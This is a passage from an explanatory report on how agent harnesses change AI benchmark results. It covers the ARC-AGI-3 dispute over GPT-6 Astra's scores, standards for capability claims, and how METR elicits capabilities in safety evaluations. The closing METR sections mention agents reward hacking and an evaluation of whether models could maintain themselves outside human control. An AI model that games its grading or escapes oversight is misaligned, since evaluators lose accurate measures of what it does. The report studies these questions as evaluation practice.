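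The choice of models may explain why these swings differ from Liu and Han's results. Both studies tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the software tasks in *When Agents Fail*, the DeepSeek model's scores ranged only from 31.1 to 36.1 across the four harnesses, and the Qwen model's from 15.0 to 26.7. Scores varied much more for MiniMax M3 (30.6 to 62.8) and Kimi K2.7 (10.6 to 48.9), which Liu and Han did not test. Some models seem to be much more sensitive to the harness than others, and a study's conclusion may depend on how many of them it includes.

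The broadest comparison is *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. An agent earns partial credit for the parts of a task it completes, but scores zero if it breaks a safety rule. The gap between a model's best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

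Some of this variation was similar across models. Nanobot, a lightweight harness, came last with six of the ten models. But six of the seven harnesses scored highest with at least one model, and the order of some models depended on the harness. Kimi-K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Terra by 8.5 points in Claude Code and led it by 2.4 in OpenCode. The averages predict a score of about 67 for Kimi-K3 in Claude Code, but it scored 60. Using a harness from the model's own developer did not help much here. Codex, OpenAI's harness, was not the best one for any of the three OpenAI models on the 274 tasks.

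Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, so a harness may have come first with some model by luck. One of their checks suggests that this happened often. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one shared harness for all the models, this changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. It raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points, a smaller gain than the gaps between individual scores suggest.

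*EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares six harnesses on six models and does find a native advantage among stronger models. Claude Code did best with Claude Opus 5, and Codex did best with GPT-6 Astra. EvoX, the researchers' own harness, led on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, beating the average of the other five harnesses by 10.7 and 7.9 points. Overall, the top four harnesses scored between 54.4% and 56.2%. The results for Claude Code and Codex are more credible than the result for EvoX, because the researchers had a reason to favor their own harness but not the other two.

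### Dividing the variation between model and harness

Wang and colleagues ran each of five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts. They then used their method to divide the variation in scores by source. On average across four types of task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation, differences between harnesses for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

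Some of the interaction is probably luck, because a pairing that happens to have three good runs looks like a good match. Even if no model suited any harness better than another, the variation between repeated runs would produce an apparent interaction of about 6% with this design. (The calculation is 18% × 16/50, where 16 is the number of independent comparisons behind the interaction and 50 is the number behind the repeated runs.) About half of the 12% may therefore be real. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, Wang and colleagues could not show that the leading harness was better than the runner-up. In both exceptions, the model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the leading harness was Anthropic's Claude Code.

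Each factor's share of the variation also depended heavily on the task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and its interaction with the model together made up 40% of the variation. In clinical data workflows, where hardly any attempt succeeded, differences between runs alone accounted for 40%. These percentages depend on which models and harnesses were tested. Adding a very weak model would have raised the model's share, even with no change in how the harnesses worked.

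The harness mostly affected whether the agent delivered an answer at all. Wang and colleagues examined this for the five models on clinical calculation and patient history tasks. On questions that an agent answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between the best and worst harness. The share of attempts that produced an answer differed by as much as 54 points. In one harness, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of its 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

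Most of these poor pairings are better described as cases where the model reasons about a patient roughly as well as before but never writes the answer file. A hospital that buys the agent still gets no answer, but it is easier to say that the model has the ability and the harness failed to collect its answer. If changing the harness made the model's reasoning worse, it would be difficult to describe the model's ability apart from the harness.

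### Similar scores at different costs

In Vats and Golev's comparison, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while token use differed by a factor of up to 40. The intervals for all the pass-rate gaps except the largest included zero.

They also found that each harness tended to fail in the same way with both of their models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Failures in Goose were mostly reasoning errors. In OpenHands, agents more often failed to check their work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they idled until time ran out. This is evidence against a strong interaction between model and harness, since a fault that appears with either model seems to come from the harness, but the evidence is limited because they tested only two models.

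In Liu and Han's data, the harness's effect on cost depends on the model. On the same 45 tasks, OpenCode was the cheapest of the three harnesses for GLM-5.3-Flash and the most expensive for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, costs in the three harnesses were within 8% of one another.

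The cost of a run depends on how much text the harness sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. mini-SWE-agent sends the least text at the start, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the harness resends the growing history at each step. As a result, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens. Nobody could have predicted this from the harness's code or from the model's behaviour elsewhere.

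### Do stronger models depend less on their harness?

Most experiments on training a model and harness together used small models. The case for treating the pair as one system would be weaker if large models could work in any harness, and there is some evidence that they can. Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, tested models in their native harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the results with each model's score on a general index of intelligence.

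| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

These are the three largest and three smallest losses among 13 models. Across all 13, models with a higher intelligence index tended to lose less, and the index accounted for about 30% of the variation in loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real relationship (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic,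 so the pattern might reflect Anthropic's training rather than capability.

Yao and colleagues found a similar trend across their ten models. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. The rank correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because a model that does terribly in one or two harnesses will have both a low average and a large spread, whatever its general ability. A fairer test would measure ability independently of these scores, as micjm did.

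The trend also depended on what counted as success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and fairly steady results, but the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9.1 points between harnesses, compared with 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted in advance that stronger models would vary less between harnesses, but the prediction failed. The study ran five models in three harness designs on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web and read files. One design was the plain ReAct loop, another wrote a plan before acting, and a third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Results on the easier questions roughly fit the prediction. The gap between the best and worst design was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro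 and 4 for GPT-5.5. On the harder questions, the gap was 20 points for Haiku, but it was larger for Opus (14 points) than for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 (10 points). After Starace excluded attempts spoiled by a software fault, the gap for Opus rose to 28 points, the largest in the study.

The 28 points are uncertain for three reasons. The fault mostly affected the two more structured designs, so the remaining attempts may not be a fair sample. The plain loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool. Finally, Starace ran all the models with their private reasoning switched off to save money. A harness that makes the model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the structured designs may have looked more useful than they would with reasoning on. Consistent with this, when Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points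 in the minimal harness but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode.

Stronger models may be better able to work around what a harness lacks, but they may also lose more when a harness restricts them. In Goose, other models read files through the command line, while Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly called a file-reading tool that the harness did not provide. Ramp's generic harness was bare, and the best models did almost as well without the extra features. CORE-Agent gave detailed low-level instructions, and Opus 4.5 scored lower in it than Opus 4.1 had. If this is right, switching to a simple harness will change results less as models improve, while switching to a prescriptive one may change them more. This remains a guess, because none of these studies varied a harness's missing features and its restrictions separately.

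### Why the studies disagree

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are the hardest to reconcile. Moving it from a generic harness to Claude Code made no detectable difference in METR's test but raised its CORE-Bench score by 36 points. The model and the native harness were nominally the same in both tests, so the discrepancy must come mainly from the tasks, the generic harnesses or chance.

The effect of swapping the harness depends on the task. Which harness did better changed with the task for Opus 4.8 in Arjmandi's study and for MiniMax M3 in *When Agents Fail*. Most results showing little effect come from software repair, where a model needs little more than a way to run commands and edit files, and where developers have trained their models heavily. Liu and Han also found small differences on spreadsheets and data analysis, but they tested only one model there, and its results on the larger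 set of software tasks also changed little between harnesses.

How timeouts are scored can change which harness wins. Arjmandi stopped every attempt after 20 minutes and graded the code written so far. With Opus 4.8, the generic harness reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts and the native harness in one. Eleven of those 32 attempts contained a correct solution, and Arjmandi counted them as successes. An earlier plan for the study would have counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the generic harness's score drops from 50.0% to 43.1%, and the native harness goes from about one point behind to more than five points ahead. Someone who wants to know what the model can do would count the eleven solutions, but a customer who needs the agent to finish by itself might not.

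Small studies often miss real harness effects, and they also produce false ones. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks will detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. False effects can appear even with 445 tasks. In one of Liu and Han's runs with that many, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a statistically significant gap, although the three harnesses had been within 0.2 points of one another in the earlier run. A researcher who had done only the later run would have reported a harness effect.

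But chance is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap. The most likely cause of a gap that large is that one harness removes something the model relies on or fails to pass along the model's work. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A reader who saw only the lower score might have blamed the harness's design or its fit with the model, when the problem was the connection.

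Wang and colleagues tested some of these causes one at a time, in a harness that let them switch off single functions. One switch hid the tools behind a search function. Models had to call the tools they found through a special command, but they tended to call them directly by name, and the harness rejected those calls. This happened to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. It scored the same as it had without the search function but used three times as many tokens. Hermes, a harness in practical use, has a similar function. Turning that function off raised the same model's success rate on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

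Another switch removed the written plan that the harness displayed at every turn. On browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B then ended its attempts much earlier, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no clear change. The effect of these few lines of harness code therefore depended on the model, and the early stopping explains the drop for GPT-OSS-120B.

A generic harness can therefore differ from a developer's own in two ways. It can leave out refinements that the developer added for its model, though evidence from METR, Ramp, and Liu and Han suggests that strong models often manage without them. Or it can break something basic, such as how the model calls tools, continues a long answer or keeps its earlier reasoning. The same two explanations are possible for the gap between scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark examined in the next section. Averaging scores across harnesses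 hides this difference, and so does calling a harness "native", since a developer's own harness can also be poorly suited to a test with no user.

One result suggests that at least some leading models do not depend on the details of their native harness. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks in three altered versions of Claude Code: one without the file-editing tools, one without the command line, and one from a year earlier. The model had solved 35 or 36 tasks in the unaltered harness, and it came within one task of that in each altered version. A moderate loss could go undetected with only 45 tasks, and the changes left the rest of Claude Code in place. But if training had fitted the weights tightly to particular tools, removing those tools should have lowered the score more.

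## What counts as the model in a capability claim

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The same model had scored 62.7% in a simpler harness. The two scores came out of a longer dispute about which parts of the surrounding software belong to the model. That dispute began with the benchmark's design.

### A test with as little harness as possible

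*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that come without instructions. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and must find out by trial what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation, a nonprofit, kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish on their first encounter. It published 25 games as a demonstration, reserved 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and kept another 55 fully private for a competition.

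The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is a human baseline. A player who takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A player who gets equally far with twice as many actions scores 10%. Reasoning does not count as an action.

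For its official scores, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. The foundation described this as testing without a harness, though strictly speaking it used a very small one. A program still assembled each prompt, passed the chosen action to the game and controlled how much of the past the model saw.

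The foundation kept the harness small because it wanted to measure the model rather than the human work that goes into a specialised tool. It defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody specifically prepared the system for. Someone who knows the games can write much of the solution into a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

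Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code on the record of its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress, because success on games their designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

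That conclusion goes a little too far, because the harness carried over to at least one new game, TR87, which was not among the three the researchers had worked with. But the results show that code written around a model can raise its score from zero to nearly perfect and that the effect is hard to predict, which is reason enough not to publish such scores as the model's own.

Even the official test did not isolate the weights. The foundation sent its prompts to each company's servers, and it acknowledged that a company might be running its own tools behind that interface. It also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up behind the interface. It noted that step-by-step reasoning began as something outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and that OpenAI later sold it as part of a model called o1. The official test therefore counted whatever ran behind the company's interface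 as part of the model, so a feature that was once part of the harness could later count as part of the model.

### What the official harness left out

When the foundation launched the benchmark, the best official score was 0.50%, from Opus 4.6. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already finished a full-length Pokémon game, so the company examined some of its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

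One was its treatment of private reasoning, the text these models write before they reply, which users normally do not see. The official harness kept the record of moves and the model's brief visible notes but discarded the private reasoning after every action. Suppose that on its tenth move a model works out that a blue block slides only when a red one is beside it, and then replies "left". On the eleventh move it sees the grid and the word "left". Unless it also wrote the rule in its visible reply, it has to work the rule out again.

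The harness also limited the length of the history, dropping the oldest messages once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 42 grids would fill that space, while a single late level can take about 50 actions.

OpenAI says it neither trains nor deploys its models this way. Its models use retained reasoning and compaction in training, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. With retained reasoning, the model receives its earlier private reasoning after each action, along with the moves and replies. Developers using OpenAI's current programming interface, the Responses API, get this by sending the previous response's identifier with each new request. Compaction summarises old history instead of dropping it, so a rule the model discovers on the tenth move can still be available on the hundredth if the summary includes it.

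With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that Sol spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Suppose interpreting a game takes 500 tokens and choosing a move takes 100. A model that does both before each of 100 moves writes 60,000 tokens, while one that interprets the game only once writes 10,500.

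Sol could have raised its score this much by completing the same levels with about 41% fewer actions, because the formula squares efficiency. The higher score therefore does not mean that Sol solved three times as many levels. Sol did get further in at least one game. No leading model had passed that game's first level in the official harness, and Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI also measured its length limit in tokens instead of characters, but considers the two nearly equivalent here because most of the text is grids.

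The 38.3% should not be compared with Sol's official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also an official score. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, later estimated in a Hacker News thread (*GPT-6 Astra*, started by kibae) that Sol would score around 30% on the semi-private games with the two settings, which would make it level with Opus 5. It is also unclear which set of games is harder. The foundation's April paper and Sanders both call the public games easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy calls them harder.

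### Chollet's line

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all users of a company's API can turn on. He conceded that different companies' settings could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

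His rule depends on where a setting came from and who can use it, not on whether the developer trained the model with it. Retained reasoning and compaction satisfy the rule. The program that replays human moves does not, and neither does the Duke harness, because it was built for these games.

Other cases are harder to classify. In August, *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas) introduced an open-source coding harness in which the model's only tool is a Python session, which it can also use to search its own history. The paper reported that Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in this harness, presumably on the public games, since outsiders cannot obtain the others. The harness is meant for general use and anyone can install it, which satisfies the spirit of Chollet's rule. But it is a separate program rather than a setting in Anthropic's interface, and it does more than preserve the model's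 memory, because the model can use Python to write a program that searches for the moves.

ARC Prize later treated testing a model with this kind of tool as a different test. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it execute its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human test-takers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

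### Two conditions, two scores

ARC Prize now reports scores under two conditions and labels them separately. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses the context features that the model's own company designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features built for it.

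It ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
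| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Changing the reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested only with the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters for these games, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% may be chance.

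Retained reasoning does not easily explain the bottom row, where the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points with effort set to "none". If that setting switches private reasoning off, there was no reasoning to retain, and the gain would have to come from compaction or another difference in how the two harnesses pass on the history. ARC Prize does not report the effect of each feature separately.

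In the Standard harness, a model's score depends partly on how well it takes notes. Astra was unusually good at this. It invented a terse, algebra-like notation for recording positions, rules and the next steps of a plan. ARC Prize defends the condition by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way.

### The 99.9% headline

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its results table lists that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both official scores from before ARC Prize introduced the adapter. A footnote says that Astra ran with two settings changed to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark.

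TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison with 99.9%. The article accepted that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, but objected that an assembled system had earned the 99.9% while OpenAI was selling a model. On Hacker News, Sanders agreed that the comparison with Sol was not like for like. He said OpenAI had no adapter score for Sol on these games and estimated that it would be about 30%, which would make the improvement "more like 30% -> 99% than 8% -> 99%".

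With that estimate, it is possible to work out roughly how much of the rise came from the new model.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The score rose 92.1 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. If the model changes first, it accounts for about 55 points and the harness for 37. If the harness changes first, it accounts for about 22 points and the model for 70. The interaction effect is about 15 points. These numbers are rough, because one of them is a guess and Astra had almost reached the maximum score.

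TNW's headline is too strong, since the new model accounts for most of the rise in either order. But OpenAI's table was also misleading, because it listed scores from different harnesses side by side and disclosed the difference only in a footnote. According to a commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread, OpenAI also stated on the scorecard that Sol would score about 30% with the same harness, but still displayed 7.8% as Sol's score.

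### Which score is the model's?

Someone who sees the model and its harness as one trained system will prefer the 99.9% score. OpenAI trains its weights for a setting where earlier reasoning stays available, so the Standard harness tests them in a pairing that the company neither trains nor sells. But the Provider Adapter is a program for playing these games with OpenAI's context features switched on, while Codex has its own instructions and tools, so 99.9% is not the product's score either. Along with Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, because repeated summaries can lose details. OpenAI planned to make this feature the default within weeks, after which a harness with only retained reasoning and compaction would no longer match what Codex users had.

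If the model is the unit, either number can be defended. The argument for the 62.7% is that it comes from an interface that is the same for every company, which seems to suit a comparison of models. The argument against it, from Zhang and colleagues, is that any standard harness contains design choices that interact with the models' own properties. Running the same code for every model therefore treats them equally only in a narrow sense. If the harness discards private reasoning, for example, a model that thinks mostly in private loses a lot, while one that thinks in its visible replies loses little.

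The argument for using the 99.9% score is that the same weights achieved it without a code interpreter or any hints about the games. If the claim is about what the weights could do, it should use the best score achieved under fair conditions. This seems the stronger argument, but it doesn't justify ranking Astra against models that nobody has tested under equally favourable conditions.

ARC Prize's policy of publishing both scores amounts to the third view, that the unit depends on the question. Working out how much better Astra is than Sol requires all four numbers in the table above, one of which does not exist yet.

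### Is retained reasoning an aid?

If "model" means the weights, then retained reasoning is not part of the model, because software outside the network stores the text and sends it back. It is more useful to ask whether someone making a claim about the model's ability can assume retained reasoning, as they assume electricity, or must report it as help.

OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models with the setting. That is a good reason to test with it, but it cannot be enough to make the setting part of the model. The same argument would cover a web search tool, or a harness full of advice about ARC-AGI-3, if a developer trained a model with it. Chollet's rule would exclude the advice but might allow the search tool.

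One way to classify a setting is by what it gives the model that the model did not already have. Retained reasoning returns text that the model wrote, without adding hints from a programmer or doing any calculation. People taking the test also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody counted their memory as an aid. By this comparison, retained reasoning is like ordinary memory, while a Python session is a tool. Compaction is closer to the border between the two because an engineer has to choose when and how to summarise, although the material is still the agent's own history.

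Defenders of the Standard harness can reasonably reply that it does not wipe the model's memory either. The model can keep any information by writing it in notes, and choosing what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. The notes also make the result easier to check, because ARC Prize can read everything that passes from one turn to the next in the Standard harness but cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

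Part of the 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores may also come from unfamiliarity, because the Standard harness both removes information and puts the model in a situation that its training did not cover. A developer could separate these two effects by training a copy of the model in the Standard harness for a while. If the copy recovered most of the 37 points, the original had mainly lacked practice in taking notes. Otherwise, the harness lacked something that practice could not replace. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has reported such a test. Opus 5's 95.5% in Prime Agent suggests that a model can benefit greatly from a harness it was not trained in, but Prime Agent also gave it Python.

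### What a complete claim states

A capability claim should identify the weights, the harness and its version, the settings, the tools, the budget and the set of tasks. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores* and the reaction to it show what goes wrong when readers lose track of which tasks were used, but each of the other items can also change a score or its meaning.

The same model name can refer to different weights or configurations. For example, OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version it offers to developers and in Codex.

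*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record for the harness with eight components: planning and control of the loop, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checking and logging, and handling of retries and timeouts. In such a record, the described difference between Astra's two conditions would appear under context and memory, while PRO-LONG would also differ under tools. Gertler and colleagues also want the record to include changes during a run, because some agents can now edit their own tools and configuration.

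Current practice falls well short of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored eight agent benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how fully their papers described the harness. Seven scored 0.5. They described the harness and tools in some form, but none identified the exact software environment with a digest, a short code computed from the files that changes if any of them does. The eighth scored 0. None of the eight received any credit for reporting costs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly argues that scores for agents that operate a desktop are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the versions of the operating system, the applications and the harness.

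A developer making a capability claim should explain how it chose the model's settings, including reasoning effort. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement, sent to journalists in advance, gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI says that its tables show the highest score at any effort level, so the published figure is the best of six runs. The choice of effort level makes little difference here, but it could have changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness.

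A budget can be a sum of money, a number of tokens or a limit on turns. In OpenAI's table, Sol scored 5.5% on a recent set of tasks that involve exploiting web browser flaws. OpenAI attributes this low score in a footnote to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and reports that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of an ARC-AGI-3 run at $10,000, and all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that cap.

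A complete version of OpenAI's claim would be only slightly longer than a headline: in September 2026, the version of GPT-6 Astra offered to developers scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in one run, which cost $18,817. The run used a specified version of the Provider Adapter at high reasoning effort, with retained reasoning and compaction but without a code interpreter or web search. The best of the model's six runs in the Standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,098.

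## What safety evaluations should test

A safety evaluator has to consider how a model would perform outside the test conditions. This matters less for a leaderboard, where little harm follows if a model would have scored higher under conditions the organisers didn't choose. To judge whether a model could help cause serious harm, the evaluator needs to know what the weights could do in the best harness anyone might build. Judging how an agent behaves requires knowing what the weights do in the harness that people actually use.

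### Capability tests give lower bounds

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of hard tasks, and the model solves 35% in the evaluator's harness. Chance aside, its score in the best possible harness is at least 35%, but it could be 40% or 70%. A score of 55% would have shown that the model is dangerous by this standard, because one harness that works is enough. Ruling the danger out requires an argument about harnesses that nobody has tried. Open Philanthropy, a funder, has called for capability tests that can rule serious risks in and not just out.

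Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance, and Starace set out to measure how much it matters. In the GAIA experiment, every pairing of model and harness got three attempts at each of 139 questions, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in the design with a planner, an actor and a rater. That 28-point gap is uncertain, but Starace cites a study that found a similar one, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In the invented example, a gain of either size would take the model from 35% to well past the danger line.

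Starace proposes running at least one alternative harness to see whether the score changes. This requires few resources, and it would have exposed the problem with Opus. It would have worked less well for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 69% on the harder questions in the plain loop, 75% with the planner, actor and rater, and 86% when it wrote a full plan first. An evaluator who began with the plain loop and then tried the second design would have seen a gain of 6 points, and might have stopped 11 points short of the best of the three results. Testing a second harness can show that a score depends on the harness, but a small difference between two harnesses is weak evidence that a third would make no difference.

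### How METR chooses a harness

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has the agent attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

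p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)ᵇ],

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, T is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = T the fraction t/T is 1, so p is 1/2 whatever b is. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which together imply that b is about 0.82. The curve then predicts success on about 29% of eight-hour tasks.

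Before collecting these results, METR runs the new model on a small development set of tasks, picks a suitable harness (ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex or another), and fixes problems that cause failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the larger test set, with six attempts per task. Because the sets are separate, lucky results during harness selection don't inflate the published score. Afterwards METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets credit by cheating. Roughly a thousand runs could theoretically finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes one to two weeks.

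The amount of elicitation varies between models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper, did less for the rest, and called its figures reasonable lower bounds. Some of those bounds are therefore probably tighter than others, which matters when reading a trend across them.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

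In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of this model and was unusually open about what the evaluation could have missed. METR asked whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or maintain themselves outside human control. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that interval comes from resampling the tasks. All the main runs used METR's own harness, so the interval does not account for how the model might perform with a better one.

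METR checked that possibility separately by trying Codex, the product the model was trained for, and a simple harness with automatic compaction. The model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's own harness, and its estimated horizon in Codex was under an hour. The comparison is rough because METR could not run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that Codex was built for somewhat different workflows, and its later tests of Codex and Claude Code also found no advantage for native harnesses. An evaluator who insisted on Codex because OpenAI had trained the model with it would have underestimated the model's horizon by more than half. But Codex would have been the right choice for a test of behaviour, because customers use it.

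METR also varied the token budget, the task set and the scoring. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found that tokens beyond 5 million added little. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting reward hacks as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and doing both raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR relied on OpenAI for what it could not test. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance, had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, since a developer has usually tried many harnesses already. But METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

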